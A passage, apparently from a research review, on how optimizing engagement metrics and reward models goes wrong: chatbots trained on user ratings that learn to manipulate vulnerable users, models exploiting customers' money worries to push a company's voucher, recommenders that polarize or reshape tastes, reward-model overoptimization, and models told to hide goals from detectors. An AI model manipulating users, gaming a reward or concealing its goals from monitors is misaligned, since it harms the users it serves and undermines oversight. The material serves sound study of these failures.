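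The simulation is good evidence of what training does with this kind of feedback, but not of how many real users give it or whether they do so consistently enough for a model to learn from it. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to manipulative replies depended on framing and context and wasn't necessarily a fixed trait. Real ratings may therefore be noisier than those in a simulation with two fixed kinds of user. But if almost anyone can be gameable at some point, a company can't protect people just by identifying a vulnerable group.

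Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This only suggests a link, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, and other companies may train on feedback without saying so. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence that ratings from real users can make a chatbot sycophantic, but not that a chatbot learns to single out particular users.

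Llama-3-8B is also far weaker than today's models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them recent, but gave them a written goal instead of training them on feedback. In one case, an airline's chatbot had to get a customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Each customer message had two versions, one disclosing a difficulty such as being short of money and the other stating the opposite.

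Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to push the company's option. Among the nine open-source models, disclosing money worries raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than the opposite statement did. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, even with instructions to promote it. To find out whether ratings would teach a current model to exploit customers' weaknesses without instructions, researchers would have to repeat the 2024 training on one, ideally with real people's ratings on topics where bad advice does little harm.

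### Predicting a taste or changing it

A recommender usually can't write its own replies, but its recommendations can change what people like. It can therefore get more clicks by predicting people's tastes better or by changing those tastes.

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of posts about cooking and 30% of posts about a political feud. After seeing ten posts about the feud, the user is hooked and clicks on 60% of them. Over 100 posts, a recommender that shows only cooking gets 40 clicks. One that shows only the feud gets 3 clicks from the first ten posts and 54 from the other 90, or 57 in total. A system rewarded only for the next click would choose cooking, but one rewarded over many sessions can learn that the feud brings more clicks later.

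In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) demonstrated this with a simulation. Their system made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people click more on posts from their own side. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations learning which side a user was on, and the second quarter showing mostly opposing posts, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to posts from the user's own side. It didn't use this strategy with the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't shift.

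The polarizing strategy got about as many clicks as a simple system that recommended at random for the first third and then kept to the most-clicked source. Repeated training runs still produced the polarizing strategy, so a company can't assume that training will find a harmless strategy just because one works about as well.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Some tastes also made users more predictable. The table shows how users' choices scored when judged by the tastes they had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes a random feed would have given them.

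| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely fixed this but cut engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company might not accept. The system that optimized only for the next choice also changed people's tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-term system would get more engagement by changing tastes, and acknowledge that real settings may differ.

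### Changing who the users are

A recommender can also raise its overall accuracy by driving away people who are hard to predict. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for 50 users and 60% of the time for another 50, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If 40 of the less predictable users leave, accuracy rises to 85%, although the recommender predicts nobody's clicks any better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news site where recommendations affected both what users liked and how often they came back. Each recommender learned only to predict the next click. In some runs, the researchers trained 20 recommenders together and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Users' interests and the mix of users changed faster in those runs. A recommender that happened to make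 its users more predictable was more accurate and so more likely to be kept, even though its own training never rewarded it for later effects.

A company that keeps the versions with the best long-run retention applies similar selection. Training each version only on the next click may therefore not be enough to prevent manipulation. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating recommenders among different groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

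All of these recommender results come from simulations in which the researchers gave the system a way to change its users. They show that a system can find such a way through training, but not that real people's tastes are as easy to change as those of simulated users.

### When a change in taste is ordinary learning

Tastes can also change for good reasons. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation and grows to love it has gained something. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

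Carroll and colleagues use the random feed as a rough stand-in for how tastes would change without a recommender. A random feed would rarely play enough jazz for anyone to acquire the taste, so this comparison would flag the jazz fan as well as the person hooked on a political feud. The researchers accept such false alarms and suggest treating a large difference as a reason to investigate.

If a company asked people whether they were glad their tastes had changed, they would judge the change by their new tastes. The company would learn more by also asking new users what they would like to become interested in, and later offering to reset their feeds to match their original tastes.

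### What would count as evidence from a deployed system

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it wouldn't have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes. A company can't create that world, but it could approximate the test by training one version on actual engagement over many sessions and another on the engagement it would expect if tastes had stayed the same.

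The company would then assign users at random to the two versions for several months. Occasionally it would show everyone the same random selection of posts, to measure tastes separately from the ranking. It would also survey users, including those who had stopped using the product, about whether they wanted their old feed back. It would have strong evidence of exploitation if the long-term version changed tastes more, gained engagement as a result, and left more people wanting their old feed back.

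A company could train two versions of its chatbot that differ only in whether users' ratings count towards the reward, then send both the same requests, varying the personal details in them. If only the version trained on ratings gave worse advice to people who seemed dependent on it, the ratings would be the likely cause. The company would also have to ask real users some weeks later how the advice had turned out. A single manipulative reply would prove little, because a model can pick up manipulative language from text written by people.

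Outsiders can do only part of this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a deployed recommender is difficult to study without its owner's permission, which is rarely given because the results might damage the owner's reputation. Auditors can open test accounts and vary what they disclose, but they can't see how the company trained the system. Even a goal written in plain language can be hard to detect from outside. When Jiang, Li and colleagues told models to hide the company's goal, detectors trained on openly pursued goals became unreliable, though training the detectors on more styles of instruction helped considerably.

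## Which failures get worse as systems are optimized harder?

Harder optimization worsens extremal failures most directly, because it pushes the metric into ranges that nobody has observed. In regressional failures, the metric increasingly overstates benefit, but benefit usually keeps rising. Causal and adversarial failures depend less on how hard a company optimizes than on what else can move the metric and who gains from moving it. Theorems and experiments with language models support the claims about extremal and regressional failures, but the claims about the other two are mostly inference.

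### When benefit keeps rising

The theorems again use M = G + ξ, where the metric M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. They describe how the average G of everything with M above a threshold m changes as m rises.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi let G and ξ follow a joint bell curve in which the two may be related. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is positive if ξ tends to be high when G is high. For high thresholds,

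average G ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, benefit rises by 0.8 for every point added to the threshold. If c is 1, it rises by only 0.71, because discrepancy makes up more of a high score.

Their proof covers cases where the goal varies more than the discrepancy, and in those cases benefit always rises. If the discrepancy varies more, the same formula can give a negative slope. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, benefit falls by 0.25 for each point the metric rises. But under a joint bell curve, benefit moves in the same direction at every threshold, so a company that measured benefit could find the problem in ordinary data before it optimized hard.

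### Benign, weak and strong cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold rises without limit.

| Case | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although M says less and less about differences among the selected items |
| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

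Which case applies depends largely on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare. The table compares three distributions of ξ: a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, and a heavy-tailed power law, in which the chance of a discrepancy above x falls in proportion to 1/x³. For all three, benefit is assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of ξ.

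| Items selected | Average benefit, bell curve | Average benefit, exponential | Average benefit, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| M above 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| M above 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| M above 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Under the power law, an item of benefit 1 needs a discrepancy of 0.1 to pass a threshold of 1.1, while an item of benefit 0 needs a discrepancy of 1.1, which is 1,331 times rarer. At a threshold of 10, they need discrepancies of 9 and 10, and the better item is only 1.4 times as likely to pass. A very high score is therefore almost no evidence of benefit, and selecting on it is hardly better than picking at random.

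El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for both the exponential and the power law. They call the power-law case strong because M and G become negatively correlated among the selected items. It is weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because benefit falls back only to its average.

Selected items can have below-average benefit if the largest discrepancies belong to the least beneficial items. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which benefit averages 1 before selection and large discrepancies are more likely when benefit is low. In one version, items with M above 10 have an average benefit of about 0.14. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which benefit falls without limit even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of benefit, so checking only the average and variance would not reveal the problem.

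Heavy tails can also help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if benefit has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, for instance because a few videos change people's lives, the metric becomes an excellent guide to benefit among the highest-scoring candidates. When the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the problem may appear only under very strong selection. In one of their calculations, it appeared only among roughly the top one in four million candidates.

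### One bad candidate in a thousand

A gap between the metric and the benefit can do damage even if its size is limited. Suppose the benefit of a company's candidates follows a standard bell curve and the metric equals the benefit, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a benefit of −3 and a metric of 7. The company picks the candidate with the highest metric.

| Candidates compared | Chance of picking a bad one | Expected metric | Expected benefit |
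|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.6 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 7.0 | −3.0 |

Benefit rises as the company compares more candidates, up to about 70, so the flawed metric is useful up to that point. Beyond it, the metric keeps improving while benefit falls, which makes this an extremal failure.

The metric and the benefit have a correlation of 0.95 across all candidates. An analyst who checked 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of finding no bad ones, in which case the metric would look perfect. Checking the highest-scoring candidates would reveal the problem much sooner.

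El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a more cautious rule for heavy-tailed discrepancies. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule comes from particular distributions, and in the example above, a correlation of 0.95 was enough to pick the best of 70.

The example also shows a limitation of theorems about infinitely high thresholds. If the company compared more than about a trillion candidates, it would start to find ordinary ones with a benefit above 7, and the outcome would recover. Because of this recovery, the example doesn't meet the formal definition of the strong case, even though no company could compare that many candidates.

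El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender, trying 100,000 versions of its algorithm on a model user whose tastes drift towards what the algorithm shows. The test used to choose among the versions gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Test scores correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8, yet the version with the best test score delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction the best version would have. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real products.

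### Experiments with reward models

The best measurements of this pattern come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported what happens when developers optimize a chatbot's replies against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against one of those, and checked the result with the gold model.

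The gold score first rose and then fell. For picking the best of n replies, it followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the replies from what the chatbot would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, picking from about 150 replies gives the highest score, and picking from 60,000 gives a score a third lower. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

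Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall, and therefore the β term, mainly to extremal failure, since regressional failure with well-behaved noise can't produce a fall. Larger reward models and more training data weakened the effect. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance. These results were observed, but the gold standard was itself a model, so they don't capture any gap between that model and real people.

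A flawed metric doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the simple case where every output's score is too high by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so harder selection does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by which outputs are scored too high. Training can go badly wrong if a bad output scores above the best one. Even a middling score for a bad output can slow learning if the model already produces that output often.

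*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward may change as optimization gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point, but the example with one bad candidate in 1,000 has two if the search goes on long enough. It still has two after limiting benefit to between −8 and 8 to meet the theorem's assumption of a bounded reward. The list is therefore useful but can't cover every metric.

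### How much pressure can a flawed metric take?

More data lets a company optimize harder, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log D and K)

where D is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed distance from the original model, the same quantity as d² above. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log D, so if data are the bottleneck, the largest possible gain rises by only about 41%. The proof assumes that the true values of different replies are independent and follow a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a large model standing in for people, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation.

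Companies often penalize a chatbot in training for moving far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can still earn an extremely high reward with a small penalty while being hardly more useful than before. There is no limit to how useful the model can become if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness.

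Another approach is to change how the company picks the winner. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that picking the top-scoring reply fails when there are too many candidates, and proposes a more pessimistic rule whose results don't get worse as candidates are added. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often their reply beats another one. It also finds that picking the top-scoring reply can fail, and offers a variant that provably doesn't.

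Limited capability can also make a flawed metric useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares a system that optimizes a proxy with one that acts without any information about the goal or its surroundings. It proves a result called Goldilocks' Law: however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the goal, some proxy within that limit beats the uninformed system at some level of optimization pressure. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible policies and outcomes, and that policies that look equally good in advance can turn out to differ in value. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not whether watch time is one or how hard watch time could safely be optimized.

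The same paper proves that a safe objective for a very capable system may need an impractical amount of information. The main version of the proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People can usually generalize from one outcome to others, since someone who regrets one hour of gossip videos probably regrets similar hours. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the amount of information needed would often still be huge.

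Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complex, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the metric leaves out, and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They therefore want a limit on optimization. They don't prove that the strong case is the default, and not knowing the tail is also a reason to doubt that it is heavy. A company that can't predict the breaking point may still notice it if it keeps measuring benefit as it optimizes harder.

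Nobody appears to have published measurements of the tail of the discrepancy between engagement and benefit for a real product. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails as future work. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the number of wasted minutes in a day can't have an unlimited tail, but the 1-in-1,000 example didn't have one either. A company would need to know how much of the heaviest use is worthwhile, and the published figures on heavy users don't show this.

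### What raises the pressure in practice

One source of optimization pressure is the number of experiments large platforms run, which Sigerson and colleagues put at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year. These tests are spread over many teams and features, and most of the versions tested never launch. But the launched versions build on one another, so together they change a product much more than a single choice could.

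Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a product, keeps the best, then tests 100 variations of that one, and continues for ten rounds. If the effects are independent and add up, the ten winning changes together raise the metric by about 25 standard deviations of a single change. Sets of ten random changes would have a combined standard deviation of only 3.2 on the same scale, so the product ends up almost eight combined standard deviations above the average random set. If the company instead used its 1,000 tests to compare 1,000 random sets of ten changes, the best set would be only about 3.2 combined standard deviations above that average. Real effects overlap and wear off, so this calculation overstates the distance, but a long series of ordinary tests can still move a product outside the range that anyone has studied.

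Training on user feedback can do the same thing faster. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful but scores higher than all the others. The chatbot writes ten replies to each message, and the company trains it to imitate the highest-scoring one. If it imitates them perfectly, harmful replies make up 1% of its output after one round, 10% after two, 63% after three and nearly all of it after four. These percentages match the earlier table because four rounds of picking from ten have the same effect as picking once from 10,000.

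Meta's process for its AI characters included steps like these, but Meta also collected fresh judgements from annotators between rounds. If the annotators had noticed such a reply, its score would have dropped. Gao and colleagues calculate that fresh judgements reduce the loss they attribute to extremal failure and leave regressional failure unchanged, assuming the coefficients in their formula stay the same from round to round.

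A chatbot also has far more options than a recommender. A recommender with a million videos can't show anything more gripping than the most gripping one. Once it has found the best match for each user, more optimization achieves little until someone uploads something new. A chatbot with ten plausible choices for each of 100 words could write 10¹⁰⁰ different replies. Most of them would affect the reader in much the same way, but the chatbot can still write a reply that nobody has written before and fit it to what the user has just disclosed. The simulated chatbot that learned to single out 2% of its users depended on being able to tailor its replies this way.

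The same freedom also raises the possible benefit, since the most helpful answer to someone's question may not exist in any catalogue. The company also controls what its chatbot writes, so it can train against flattery in every conversation at once, whereas a video app has to persuade thousands of uploaders. It is reasonable to infer that a chatbot can reach more extreme discrepancies, but no published experiment compares a recommender and a chatbot under equal pressure, so we can't infer that it will. The difference may shrink as people use AI to fill catalogues with new videos cheaply.

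### Causal failure depends on the levers

If a company can raise watch time only by improving its videos, selecting harder for watch time improves quality. But notifications, autoplay and delayed goodbyes give the company other ways to get the same minutes.

Suppose versions of an app differ in quality and in several other levers. Quality raises watch time and benefit equally. Each other lever raises watch time just as much but lowers benefit by half that amount. Quality and the other levers all vary independently and follow the same bell curve. The table shows the benefit of the version with the most watch time, compared with the average version.

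| Levers other than quality | Best of 100 versions | Best of 10,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| 1 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −2.8 | −4.3 |

Testing a hundred times as many versions makes any gain or loss to users about 1.5 times as large. Whether users gain or lose depends on how many ways there are to raise engagement that harm them. If there is only one, most winning versions benefit users enough to outweigh the harm, but if there are nine, the winning version usually wins through those harmful methods alone.

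The strength of each lever also matters. One lever that varies three times as much as quality is as damaging as nine ordinary ones. A company may therefore achieve more by switching off a single powerful lever, or by no longer counting the visits it produces, than by halving its number of tests.

Selection and levers aren't fully separate, because a harder search can find levers that nobody had listed. A team that tests notification schedules knows which lever it is changing, but training a chatbot on ratings may produce flattery or appeals to guilt that nobody had thought of. This is another reason to expect more trouble from training than from A/B tests. All of this is inferred from the model and from individual cases. To test it, researchers would have to vary the number of levers while keeping the strength of selection fixed, and no published study appears to have done so.

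### Adversarial failure depends on stakes and skill

People can game a system even when the company barely optimizes it. A chronological feed, for example, makes no predictions about users, but it still gives anyone who wants attention a reason to post more often.

Whether gaming is profitable matters more. Suppose it costs $5,000 to work out a trick that raises an uploader's income by 10%. Someone who earns $20,000 a year from videos would gain $2,000 and has no reason to bother. Someone who earns $200,000 would gain $20,000 and probably will. If a new tool cuts the cost to $500, the trick is profitable for both. The company's own optimization affects this calculation mainly by changing the reward for a higher metric. If a small improvement in the metric brings a much larger share of the views, more people will find the trick worth its cost.

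Skillful gaming is getting easier in at least one area, AI search. *CHASE* (2026) describes research on how publishers can get AI search tools to mention their pages. Adding statistics, quotations and citations can make a page considerably more visible, and newer methods automate the rewriting. *CHASE* itself studies what happens when a whole population of pages repeatedly adapts to a ranking, so that each page competes with others that have also adapted. Most experiments on reward models leave out this competition because they optimize a single model against a score that nobody else is trying to influence.

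Facebook's researchers observed publishers responding to its ranking formula after 2018. How that response grows with the stakes and publishers' skill is an inference. A company's past tests are a poor guide to that growth, because the people who will game a new metric have not yet had a reason to try.

When a trained model games a metric, the company itself supplies the skill to do it. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could.
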